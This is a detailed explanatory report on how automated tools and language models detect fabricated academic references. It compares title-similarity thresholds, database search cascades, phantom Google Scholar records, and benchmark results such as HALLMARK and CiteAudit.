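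Author comparison also depends on finding the right record. For references that the first pass had not settled, İlter searched again and compared the surnames of the first three authors. This flagged 67 references whose titles matched a record but whose authors differed. Four of them were fabricated, including two of the nine chimeric references. Five other chimeric references had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real work. The last two were accepted as real papers under a different title because their authors appeared to match.

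### Venues, years and versions

Venue and year are weaker evidence, because a correct reference can differ from the record in both. Venues have abbreviations and older names, and journals often publish an article online in one year and in print the next. bibtex-updater knows the variants of 17 major machine-learning venues, such as "NIPS" for NeurIPS, but it wrongly flagged many references that used other abbreviations, such as "ACM Trans. Graph." Biomedical references also vary by giving authors' initials instead of full names. bibtex-updater flagged 37.5% of 200 real references from biomedicine and from areas of computer science outside machine learning, partly because of such variations. It flagged 11.2% of a second set of real references, all biomedical, in which Kim and colleagues had replaced each field with Crossref's version, but it left most of that set undecided.

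The largest legitimate differences arise when a paper has both a preprint and a published version. The title may change, authors may join, and the venue and year usually differ. Many authors also mix the two versions in one reference, for instance by giving the preprint's arXiv number with the conference's name and year. A checker should therefore compare the reference with both versions and treat a field as correct if it matches either. *CiteAudit* makes this allowance for the year, counting it as wrong only if the gap is larger than one would expect between a preprint and its final version. A checker should still treat an author who appears in neither version as an error.

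### Combining the identifier and the title

Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, propose a similar sequence for student dissertations, checking first whether the work exists and then whether each field matches. They send failures to a person for review because databases have gaps and formats vary. İlter's results support human review. After the first automated pass, 49 references had no title match in any database, and 12 of these also had an identifier that led to a different work. Only five of the 49 were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among 277 references whose titles partly matched a real work, so a checker can't assume that partial matches are harmless variants.

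The table combines the results of the identifier check and a title search. "Candidate" means a person should review the reference. If the title search fails, the reference is "not checked" unless the identifier led to the cited title.

| Identifier result | Title search finds the same title | Title search finds only a similar title | Title search finds nothing close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to the cited title | Work exists; compare authors | Work exists; compare authors | Work exists but may be missing from the indexes; compare authors |
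| Leads to a similar title | Work exists; check for a renamed version or wrong identifier, then compare authors | Candidate: altered or chimeric; compare authors | Candidate: altered or chimeric; compare authors |
| Leads to an unrelated work | Work exists, wrong identifier; compare authors | Candidate; compare authors with the similar work | Candidate |
| Does not exist | Work exists, faulty identifier; compare authors | Candidate; compare authors with the similar work | Candidate; check the extracted text first |
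| Lookup failed | Work exists; compare authors | Not checked; retry, then compare authors | Not checked; retry |
| None given | Work exists; compare authors | Candidate; compare authors with the similar work | Candidate; may be a real work missing from the indexes |

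## Searching databases by title

When a reference has no identifier, or its identifier is inconclusive, a checker searches for the title. Sakai and colleagues explain that programs rely on titles because reference lists usually give them in full, while shortening authors to initials or "et al.", abbreviating venues and omitting page numbers. A title search can't check references that omit the title. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, excluded 18.2% of their references for this reason. Omitting titles is a common convention in parts of physics.

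### From a title to a score

The program first normalises the cited title and the database titles to remove differences that don't matter. It typically converts everything to lower case, strips accents, rejoins words broken across lines and collapses repeated spaces. Some programs also drop punctuation. When İlter traced the phantom references from the first audit, he kept only lower-case letters and digits, so that a title that had lost its spaces could still match. Formulas are harder to normalise, because one source may print a symbol where another has LaTeX code. Zhao and colleagues warn that their method may fail to match real, heavily mathematical works.

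Computing the edit distance to every title in a large index would be slow, so a search engine first picks a shortlist. It usually ranks records by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Zhao and colleagues retrieved the 20 most similar records from a combined copy of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) took the top five from each database in an audit of papers by researchers at Dutch universities. The shortlist can miss the real work when an altered title keeps few of the original words, and no scoring rule can then recover it. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) therefore also searches by embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, which can find the real work when its title has been paraphrased.

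The program then calculates the title similarity (one minus the edit distance divided by the longer title's length) for each record on the shortlist and keeps the highest score. It should compare each record's title only with the title in the reference. Otherwise, an invented paper attributed to a real conference could match the record for the whole proceedings volume, whose title also appears in the reference. İlter sent the full text of each reference to Crossref's search but scored the results against the title alone.

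Xu et al. and Sakai et al. both set the threshold at 0.9, which allows about one edit for every ten characters of the longer title.

### Two titles at the 0.9 threshold

The AugMix paper's real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", which has 77 characters. The table compares this title with the wrong title that 16 papers cite and with a fake title made for this example.

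| Cited title | Edits | Similarity | Result at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift | 33 | 1 − 33/78 = 0.58 | Flagged |
| AugMix: A robust data processing method to improve robustness and uncertainty (constructed) | 6 | 1 − 6/77 = 0.92 | Accepted |

Changing the real title to the miscited one means deleting "data processing" and a space (16 characters), then adding a space and "under data shift" (17 characters). Changing it to the constructed title only means replacing "simple" with "robust", which takes six substitutions. The checker therefore flags a real paper and accepts an invented title.

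Changing the threshold would not fix this. Loosening it enough to accept the miscited title would also let the constructed one through, and tightening it enough to reject the constructed one would flag more real titles with small errors. The score is based on the characters in a title, not their meaning. A 77-character title can contain seven edits and still match, which is enough to replace an important word, while a 30-character title can contain only three.

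Programs also compute similarity differently, so the same threshold of 0.9 can accept different titles. Zhao and colleagues count only insertions and deletions, so a substitution usually counts as two edits, and divide by the combined length of both titles. They accept a match if the result is at most 0.1, or a similarity of at least 0.9. On this scale, the miscited AugMix title scores 1 − 33/155, or 0.79, instead of 0.58, and the constructed title scores 0.94. Neither verdict changes, but a title that scores below 0.9 with one formula and above it with the other would pass one audit and fail another.

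### What the calibration shows

Xu and colleagues supported their choice of 0.9 by comparing references from published papers with references generated by language models. Of the published references, 0.4% scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of the generated ones. The published references clustered near 1.0, and the few lower scores came mostly from character-recognition errors, hyphenation and small typing errors. The scores of the generated references were spread much more widely.

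The generated group also contains many real works, because models often recall a paper correctly, and these should score above 0.9. It therefore doesn't follow that half of all fabricated references escape detection. Nor is the 50.3% independent evidence for the threshold, since it is the share of generated references that the checker classed as invalid.

A hand check by Xu and colleagues is more informative. They examined 400 of the generated references that their checker had accepted and judged all of them valid, though up to about 1,200 of the 165,000 accepted references could still be invalid. So a model that invents a reference from memory may produce a title that scores just above the threshold, like the constructed AugMix title, but this seems to be uncommon.

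Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bigger weakness: because the score covers only the title, their method may undercount fabrications that closely resemble real papers.

The 0.4% should also be treated with caution, because in a collection of 2.2 million references it would amount to about 8,800. That is far more than the 2,530 left for Xu and colleagues' reviewers after extraction errors were filtered out, and 1,301 of those turned out to be real works that a person could find by searching longer.

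### Stricter and looser matching rules

To catch titles that differ in one important word, İlter requires every substantive word of the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record. A substantive word has at least five letters and isn't a common function word. If the constructed AugMix title had "causal" instead of "robust", it would still score 0.92, but this rule would reject it because the real title contains nothing like "causal". The rule might accept "robust", since the real title contains "robustness". It also ignores short words, so it would miss a change from "text" to "code".

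Subtitles cause the opposite problem, because authors and databases often drop them. Zhao and colleagues accept a match if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one and the shorter one has at least ten letters or digits. Sakai and colleagues found a Semantic Scholar record that cuts off the title "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks" after "natural". The truncated and full titles have 60 and 86 characters, so their similarity is only 0.70, but the rule matches them. It would also accept the chimeric Self-Refine reference if its author had only added "with GPT-4" to the end of the real title.

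İlter's subtitle rule is more cautious. It splits titles at colons and question marks and compares a segment only if it contains at least three substantive words, so "AugMix" alone can't validate a title that begins with it. Neither rule matches the citation of Kenny and Keane's paper on twin-systems to the real title, because the citation abbreviates "artificial neural networks" and "case-based reasoning". Even without its subtitle, the real title has 77 characters and the cited title has 42, so their similarity can't exceed 0.55.

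Very short titles need separate treatment. Zhao and colleagues also count any two titles as a match if they differ by no more than three edits, whatever their length. This rule makes sense for a long title with a typing error, but it would also match a reference that gives its title only as "BERT" to a record called "NeRF".

Author agreement can settle many of the doubtful cases. In İlter's second pass, 98 references had a matching or similar title and authors who agreed with the record. Of these, 95 were real scholarly works, one was grey literature (material such as reports and web pages published outside journals and books) and two were chimeric. Disagreement is much weaker evidence that a reference does not exist, since most references whose authors differed from the record were also real works.

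Veerbeek found references whose authors, journal, volume and pages were all correct but whose titles were substantially different. The investigators contacted several of the researchers involved and found that the causes were often technical, such as errors in reference-management software. Veerbeek left these references out of the count.

There is little evidence on how much each refinement adds. Misra and Udandarao tested a sequence of methods on about 200 references from three models. An exact search by title and first author detected about 65% of the fabricated references. Approximate matching raised this to about 75% but caused some false alarms when different works had similar titles and authors. Their reported fabrication rates imply that the sample contained only about 30 fabricated references, so the improvement amounts to about three references.

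### Searching several databases in turn

Because no index is complete, most checkers search sources in a cascade, sending only the unmatched references to the next source. The sources that take the fewest resources to search usually come first. Xu and colleagues begin with a stored list of already verified titles, then search a local copy of DBLP, then Google Scholar, and finally the web. Veerbeek searched Crossref, OpenAlex, Scopus (a subscription index) and Google Scholar. An openly available language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then searched the web for the remaining references and could clear them but not label them as fabricated.

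Some unmatched references can be resolved without searching another database. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, the first search left 4.9% of references unmatched. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that didn't cite academic works, which reduced the figure to 2.33%. They then had the model extract the titles again from the raw text and repeated the search, which reduced it to 1.54%. They searched Google Scholar only for the remaining references. However, the filter's instructions class theses, government reports and datasets as non-academic, so the audit didn't check whether such works existed.

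Adding databases helps less than it would if their gaps were independent. A thesis from 1974 that is missing from one index is probably missing from the others. If two indexes each missed 5% of real works independently, only 0.25% would be missing from both, but overlapping gaps make the actual share higher. Each extra database also gives a fabricated title another chance to resemble a real one, so adding databases lowers the false-positive rate but can lower the detection rate too.

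| Source | What it covers | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | Works whose publishers register DOIs with it | arXiv-only preprints, many theses and older books, journals without DOIs |
| OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | Articles, conference papers and preprints in most fields | Workshop papers, theses, technical reports, small non-English journals |
| DBLP | Computer science | Other fields, most books and theses |
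| PubMed | Biomedical journal articles | Other fields, most books and conference papers |
| Google Scholar | Most fields, including books, theses and reports | Some editorials, reviews and letters; works on sites its software can't read |
| Web search | Anything on the public web | Print-only works and pages behind a login |

In Veerbeek's audit, the real works that a whole cascade failed to match included publications from before the internet, grey literature, references with translated titles, conference papers that no search engine had indexed individually, book chapters behind paywalls, and articles listed as "submitted" or "forthcoming". Fewer than one in ten of the references that Veerbeek's team checked by hand were fabricated. Similarly, only seven of the 138 references still unmatched after İlter's second pass were fabricated. Another 57 were grey literature, 56 were real scholarly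 works (13 of them absent from the indexes), and 13 were real works whose entries had been damaged during extraction.

A title search can miss a non-English work even when the index contains it. An author may cite a Dutch article by an English translation of its title while the index lists only the Dutch title, so the two strings have little in common. Zhao and colleagues noticed such cases among their unmatched biomedical references and excluded references to venues that had appeared fewer than ten times in the biomedical collection before 2023. This removes many false alarms, but it also removes any fabricated reference that names an invented or obscure journal.

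Very recent papers are a problem mainly for checkers that use a stored copy of a database. Sakai and colleagues' audit used a copy of DBLP from 1 December 2025, so any paper DBLP added later would look missing. Online services are more current but harder to use in bulk. According to Google Scholar's *Search Help*, Google adds new papers several times a week, but changes to existing records can take six to nine months or longer, so a renamed paper may stay under its old title. Google offers no bulk access to the records and blocks programs that download many results. Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both accessed Google Scholar through outside services.

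### Checking where the work should be

A failed search is much stronger evidence that a reference doesn't exist when the list searched is complete. Sakai and colleagues restricted their audit to references that mentioned arXiv or a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), because arXiv and the ACL Anthology provide well-maintained lists of their papers. Among references that their program had not matched to any ACM publication, Denny and colleagues similarly selected 904 that appeared to cite a computing-education venue. They looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and searched by hand for those without a credible record.

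A person can apply the same principle to a single reference by checking the venue that supposedly published the work. For example, a 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as an OSDI 2021 paper, without listing any authors. Xu and colleagues found nothing in Google Scholar or DBLP, then went through the complete proceedings and confirmed that OSDI had published no such paper that year.

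Veerbeek's team also did this for journals. If the cited article wasn't at the stated volume and pages, they had evidence against the reference that didn't depend on any index. They classed a reference as fabricated only if neither the title search nor this check found the article. The method can't be used for a reference with no volume or pages, such as the one to Brown and Wilson, unless someone searches everything the journal published that year.

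### Works known only from reference lists

A title search can also return an entry for a work that doesn't exist. Google Scholar marks some results "[citation]", and its help page describes these as articles that other scholarly articles have referred to but that Google hasn't found online. In an older statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Scholar Citations Cannot Be Removed*, a Google employee said that Scholar creates an entry as soon as it detects that a work exists, for example from a citation in another work. A fabricated reference in a paper can therefore lead to an entry in Scholar.

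Most checkers can't ignore these records, because many are for real works. Some are for books or reports that exist only in print. Others are what *PoP 8 new features (11)* (2022), a post about the citation-analysis program Publish or Perish, calls "stray citations", which usually arise when authors cite a real work with wrong details. The miscited AugMix title has 220 citations in Google Scholar, and a checker that relies on this count will correctly classify it as a reference to a real paper.

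Xu and colleagues found a less reassuring case in a 2024 paper from the USENIX Security conference. The paper cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps", by Zhao and others, in volume 54 (2018) of *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*. Google Scholar has a citation record for the article, so a checker that accepted any Google Scholar result would have passed the reference. A consistent group of researchers also cites the article. But Xu and colleagues found no copy of it and no entry in any major academic database. The volume and page number don't fit the journal's records for that year, and the journal's archive contains no such article. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may be an internal or restricted paper, but they still count it as untraceable.

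Sakai and colleagues found a clearer fabrication in Google Scholar, which lists "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for llms" as a paper from the ACL's 2024 conference. The conference published no such paper by the listed authors, and Sakai and colleagues found none with a similar title elsewhere. At least two papers cite it. An author who copied the reference from Google Scholar would have included a fabrication without using a language model.

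Such records existed before chatbots. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes a reference that was made up only to illustrate the publisher Elsevier's preferred format but had more than 500 citations by 2019. A more recent example is "Education Governance and Datafication", which its supposed authors, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, never wrote. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* summarises Williamson's attempt to trace it through Google Scholar. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay (2025) examined what appears to be the same reference when it had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, which would rule out ChatGPT as the source, but the outlets were so poor that the dates may be wrong.

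Zhao and colleagues measured these records most directly. They counted references that matched no real publication but did appear in Google Scholar, either as a citation record or as a title quoted in another paper. The share rose steeply from 2024 in all four of their collections, so a growing number of references without a traceable publication now return something when a checker searches for them. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that authors are copying one another's fabrications, because the count includes references with only one mention, and Google Scholar may have created some of those records from the very paper being checked.

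Zhao and colleagues accepted a citation record only if it had at least three citations or the quoted title appeared in at least three records, to avoid counting a paper as evidence for its own references. They wanted a cautious estimate across millions of references, and their main trends barely changed when they lowered the minimum to two. The rule is less suitable for judging a single reference, because it would accept both the Elsevier example and the Williamson reference.

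Several citations of the same work may not be independent. According to a study summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, the Williamson reference keeps recurring because models combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. Three authors who each asked a chatbot could therefore cite the same nonexistent article without seeing one another's papers. Topaz and colleagues found such repetition rare in biomedicine, so this mechanism probably explains only some repeated fabrications.

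OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar seem less exposed to this problem because, according to aarontay, neither appears to create a record for a reference it can't match to an indexed work. But an index that matches too loosely can attach a fabricated reference to a real paper. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, whose title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. A checker should therefore compare the printed title with the record rather than rely on an index's existing link.

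Web search has a similar weakness, because a page that cites a work looks like evidence that the work exists. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson article, the response stated that the article existed and pointed to the website of a journal that had only cited it. Sakai and colleagues guarded against the simplest form of this error by counting a reference as fabricated when a search returned only the paper under examination. A stricter checker would ignore every result that only cites the work. It would accept a publisher's page, a library's catalogue entry for a physical copy, a table of contents or the text itself, and flag references found only in other reference lists for human review.

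## Using language models to check references

A title-similarity score weights every character equally, but a language model can interpret the whole reference. It can recognise "ACM Trans. Graph." as a real journal, or detect that the listed authors work in a different field. But the same models also invent references, and they have no more information about obscure and recent papers when checking references than when generating them.

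### From memory, with lookups, or in a cascade

In the simplest set-up, a program sends the model one reference, and the model judges from memory whether it is real. Kim and colleagues wrote a prompt for their HALLMARK benchmark that tells the model to check whether the title fits the authors' known work, whether the venue exists, whether the year makes sense and whether any DOI looks properly formed. The model answers "valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain", with a confidence score and a short reason.

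A model can also query databases before it answers, a setup often called agentic. Kim and colleagues allowed up to five tool calls per reference. In one version, the model could resolve a DOI through Crossref or search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. In another, its only tool was their rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, which searches several databases.

A cascade starts with the rule-based checker and sends the model only the references that the checker can neither confirm nor refute. If the checker confirms most real references, the model can wrongly flag only the few that remain, and the cost stays low.

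### How HALLMARK was built

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, 1,036 real and 1,490 false. Most of the real ones are DBLP records of papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the false ones by changing fields in real records, for instance by giving one paper another paper's authors. They had GPT-5.1 write others, built some to evade particular checks, and took 108 from audits of published papers.

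They sorted the errors into 14 types and three tiers by how much work it takes a person to detect them. An asterisk marks the three types for which they found no documented case.

| Tier | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Easy: one check is enough | DOI that does not exist; invented venue; placeholder authors; year in the future |
| Medium: several fields must be compared | Real authors with an invented title; real paper with the wrong venue; real paper with the wrong authors; preprint cited as a conference paper; real DOI with false details; details merged from several papers*; authors missing from the list* |
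| Hard: several sources or close reading needed | Title that differs from a real one by a word or two; entirely invented but realistic reference; preprint with the wrong venue and year* |

An audit against live databases found that 52 entries first labelled false were real papers. In the set used for the main results, GPT-5.1 had written 23 of the 27 mislabelled entries, reproducing real papers when asked to invent them. Kim and colleagues corrected the labels and then had three other models judge the 52 papers. When "uncertain" was counted as a flag, the majority verdict was right for only a third of them, so a panel of models would have repeated most of the labelling mistakes.

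### Results

The table covers the main set of 513 real and 606 false entries. Kim and colleagues ran most of the tests in May 2026, and ran the cascade and the memory tests of the two Claude models in September. "By" marks the estimated latest date that a model's training data could end.

| Set-up and model | Training data end | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | |
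| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jan 2025 | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | by Aug 2024 | 61.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by Oct 2025 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by Aug 2025 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Mistral Large | by mid-2025 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Sep 2024 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jun 2025 | 86.0% | 53.3% |
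| Qwen3-VL-235B | by Jun 2025 | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jul 2024 | 89.6% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | by Oct 2024 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| **With lookups** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 with Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv | Sep 2024 | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | Sep 2024 | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | by Aug 2025 | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| **Rule-based checker and cascade** | | | |
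| bibtex-updater alone | none | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by Aug 2025 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Working from memory, Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 detected almost the same share of false entries, but DeepSeek also flagged most of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom flagged a real entry but missed more than half of the false ones. The two Claude models had the best balance between detecting false entries and not flagging real ones, yet Sonnet would still wrongly flag about eight references in a paper whose 50 references are all real.

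Smaller models did worse. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged more than 95% of all entries, so their detection rates of 97% or more show almost nothing about whether they can tell fake references from real ones. Kim and colleagues also used an automatic search to improve the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a separate test set, the new prompt cut the model's false-positive rate from 47% to 22%, but its detection rate fell from 87% to 75%.

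These rates are less stable than they appear in the table. Between May and September, Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% and its detection rate from 75.2% to 90.6%. The model name, prompt and settings were the same, so the service behind the name had evidently changed. The rates also depend on the prompt's wording. In a sample of 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21% and its detection rate from 91% to 72%. The ranking of the four models in that sample barely changed, so their ranking is more trustworthy than any single rate.

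Kim and colleagues tested three models from the first half of 2026 on only 100 entries, 70 false and 30 real. With the largest output limit, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each detected 45 of the false entries and flagged at most one real one. They seem more cautious than earlier models, but with so few real entries, the actual false-positive rate could still be around 10%. The models also caught only one or two of the five entirely invented references. Kim and colleagues classified 72 fabrications from published papers, and 40 were of this type. Newer models are now in use, and these rates may not apply to them.

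### Treating one missing record as proof

Lookups raised both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra false positives to models flagging a reference as soon as one database returns no match. To test this, they replaced the model with a fixed rule that searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title and counted a similarity of at least 0.85 as a match.

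| Flag the reference if | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| any of the three databases lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| at least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Each row uses the same searches and changes only the rule for combining them. arXiv has no record of papers never posted there, so the first rule flags most real references. The last rule avoids this but misses three-quarters of the false entries, many of which have a real title and are wrong in some other field. A checker therefore also has to compare the details of any record it finds with the reference, as bibtex-updater does.

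This is good evidence against the first rule, but only indirect evidence that the models followed it. GPT-5.1 already flagged 41% of real entries from memory, so the three databases added less than seven points. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose much more, from 13% in the May memory test to 43%, but its only tool was bibtex-updater, which had already combined several databases. The instructions may have contributed, because they described results such as "not found" and "venue mismatch" as signs of a hallucinated reference.

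Lookups don't always have this effect. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater on 341 journal references that ChatGPT had generated for Walters and Wilder in 2023, about half of them real. It detected 97.5% of the false references. It flagged only 4.5% of the real ones, compared with 47.0% on HALLMARK. The real references in this set are journal articles that the databases cover well, so the tool's reports were seldom ambiguous.

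### Papers newer than the training data

A model that works from memory can't recognise a paper published after its training cutoff. It could return "uncertain", but many models label such papers fabricated. Kim and colleagues measured this with 300 real conference papers from 2024 and 2025. Both columns use the May 2026 runs.

| Model | False positives, mainly 2021–2023 papers | False positives, 2024–2025 papers |
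|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |

GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, flagged 99% of the real papers from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose data run to August 2025, flagged 57%. Newer training data help, but the cutoff date doesn't explain all of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash have the same cutoff but flagged real papers at very different rates, and GPT-5.4 still flagged 28% of the papers from 2024, which its training data could have covered.

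The two Claude models may have done well because their training data included the papers. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave models the title and year of 150 real papers and asked for the authors and venue. Opus 4.7 could name the authors for only 29% of the papers, yet it accepted 84% of those whose authors it couldn't name. Its low false-positive rate therefore probably comes more from a tendency to accept unfamiliar papers than from recall, although a model may recognise a title even if it can't list the authors.

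All eleven models tested, including the Claude models, flagged at least 94% of the real biomedical papers and preprints dated 2026. The models gave the date as the reason in 89% of these false alarms, for example saying that 2026 was "in the future", compared with 2% of the false alarms for biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023. The prompt didn't give the current date, which a program could easily supply.

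Kim and colleagues tried a different remedy, a note in the prompt reminding the model of its cutoff and telling it to answer "uncertain" when it could not recall a paper. GPT-5.1 then stopped flagging recent real papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of recent entries, along with 53% of older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of recent entries and 9% of older ones. For recent papers, the note mostly shifts work to the person or database that must check every reference the model leaves undecided.

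### Swapped authors and near-miss titles

Most of the models caught nearly all the errors in the easy tier. They had the most trouble with real titles credited to the wrong authors and with titles that differ from a real one by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". Detecting either kind of error requires exact knowledge of one paper. GPT-5.1 detected 45% of the swapped author lists and 58% of the near-miss titles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected only 11% of the swapped lists. Opus 4.7 was the exception, detecting 94% of them.

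The references from Walters and Wilder suggest that this weakness will matter more as the models that write references improve. Sonnet 4.6 detected 94% of the false references written by GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those written by GPT-4, which invented fewer works and more often gave a real paper the wrong authors. Sonnet and GPT-5.1 each detected at most a quarter of the references with wrong authors, though the set contains only 12 of them.

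A database record easily settles such cases if the model accepts it. Kim and colleagues tested this by running bibtex-updater on every entry and adding its report to GPT-5.1's prompt. Bibtex-updater alone detected 98.5% of the swapped author lists. With the report, GPT-5.1 detected 47.8%, hardly more than from memory, because it often dismissed the mismatches as database errors. The report did reduce GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 41% to 14%. It would be safer to have a program compare the author lists and to prevent the model from overruling a clear contradiction.

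### How much the model adds to a cascade

The cascade's 99.0% detection rate and 3.7% false-positive rate are an upper bound on its performance. Kim and colleagues developed its first stage, bibtex-updater, alongside the HALLMARK benchmark, whose error types partly mirror the tool's checks. On a second set of 831 entries, the detection rate was the same, but the false-positive rate rose to 5.8%.

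The published counts also show that the language model barely improved the results. bibtex-updater accepted 498 of the 1,119 entries, rejected 384 and passed 237 to Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet classified 151 of these as false and two as valid, and left 84 undecided, which the scoring counted as flags. The whole cascade missed six false entries and flagged 19 real ones. Since Sonnet cleared only two entries, flagging all 237 without a model would have missed between four and six false entries and flagged between 19 and 21 real ones. Replacing Sonnet with GPT-5.1 gave slightly worse results than using no model, because GPT-5.1 cleared 11 entries, at least ten of which were false.

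A model helps more when the first stage can't confirm real references. In a set of biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, bibtex-updater left 108 of the 152 real ones undecided and wrongly flagged 17. Flagging the undecided ones too would have raised the false-positive rate to 82%. When Sonnet 4.6 checked the undecided references using lookups, the rate was about 19%, and the cascade detected 97.5% of the false references.

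Both Claude models, accessed through the service that Kim and colleagues used, returned an empty, filtered response for five of the 152 real references. All five were virology or immunology papers on subjects such as resistance to antiviral drugs. A checker should record such cases as "not checked".

### Scoring under other definitions

Four of HALLMARK's types of false entry describe a real paper with the wrong venue, an incomplete author list or a false claim of publication. A journal that wants correct references would want a checker to flag these, but a conference that rejects papers for inventing sources might not. Kim and colleagues therefore rescored 20 configurations on the 831-entry set, where these types make up 139 of the 519 false entries. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines correct and incorrect verdicts on both valid and false entries and is about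 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect checker.

| Checker | All 14 types count as false | Four types left out | Flags on the four types count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The cascade flagged 99% of the entries in these four types and bibtex-updater flagged 60%, so bibtex-updater moves ahead of the cascade when such flags count as errors. Of the 20 configurations, 16 changed rank.

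This re-scoring probably understates the problem. Kim and colleagues treat the other ten types as works that do not exist, but they also create several of these by changing one detail of a real paper's reference, such as using a DOI that does not resolve, a future year or an invented venue. Some of the near-miss titles differ from the original only by a hyphen or a British spelling. These types account for 159 of the 606 false entries in the main set. A checker that accepted such references as real but badly copied would lose marks for a defensible decision.

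### Why other tests disagree

Xu and colleagues got much worse results. They asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 to judge 100 references, 50 valid and 50 invalid, from their audit of conference papers, with web search on. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On average, the models accepted 30% of the valid references and caught 46% of the invalid ones. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 scored highest, at 56%, but it flagged 94 of the 100 references as invalid.

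Two of these models also appear in HALLMARK's results, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 5% of the real references in HALLMARK but 60% of those in the test by Xu and colleagues. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 15% and 62%. Both models' detection rates were also about half as high in Xu and colleagues' test.

The choice of references may explain the below-chance scores. If the valid references were among those that the audit's software had flagged and people later found by hand, they were unusually hard to trace. The invalid ones had already appeared in published papers, so a web search might have returned pages that merely cited them. Counting unusable answers as wrong could also have pushed scores below chance. Whatever the reason, 100 references of this kind are weak evidence of how a model would handle an ordinary reference list.

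*CiteAudit* tested models from late 2025 on two much larger sets. One has 3,586 real references from official records and 2,500 false ones made by altering such records. The other has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones found in manuscripts and public sources. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, and the last row is CiteAudit's own system.

| Checker | Generated set | Real-world set |
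|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91%, 0% | 78%, 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99%, 94% | 75%, 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75%, 14% | 75%, 14% |
| GPTZero | 72%, 17% | 72%, 47% |
| CiteAudit's system | 97%, 4% | 95%, 5% |

*CiteAudit* presents the two sets as consistent, citing a statistical test in which GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both. But that test covers only GPTZero and leaves out the real references. GPTZero's false-positive rate on those rose from 17% in the first set to 47% in the second. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set and nearly half of those in the second. Messier references in the second set might explain these increases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a smaller share of real references there than in the first.

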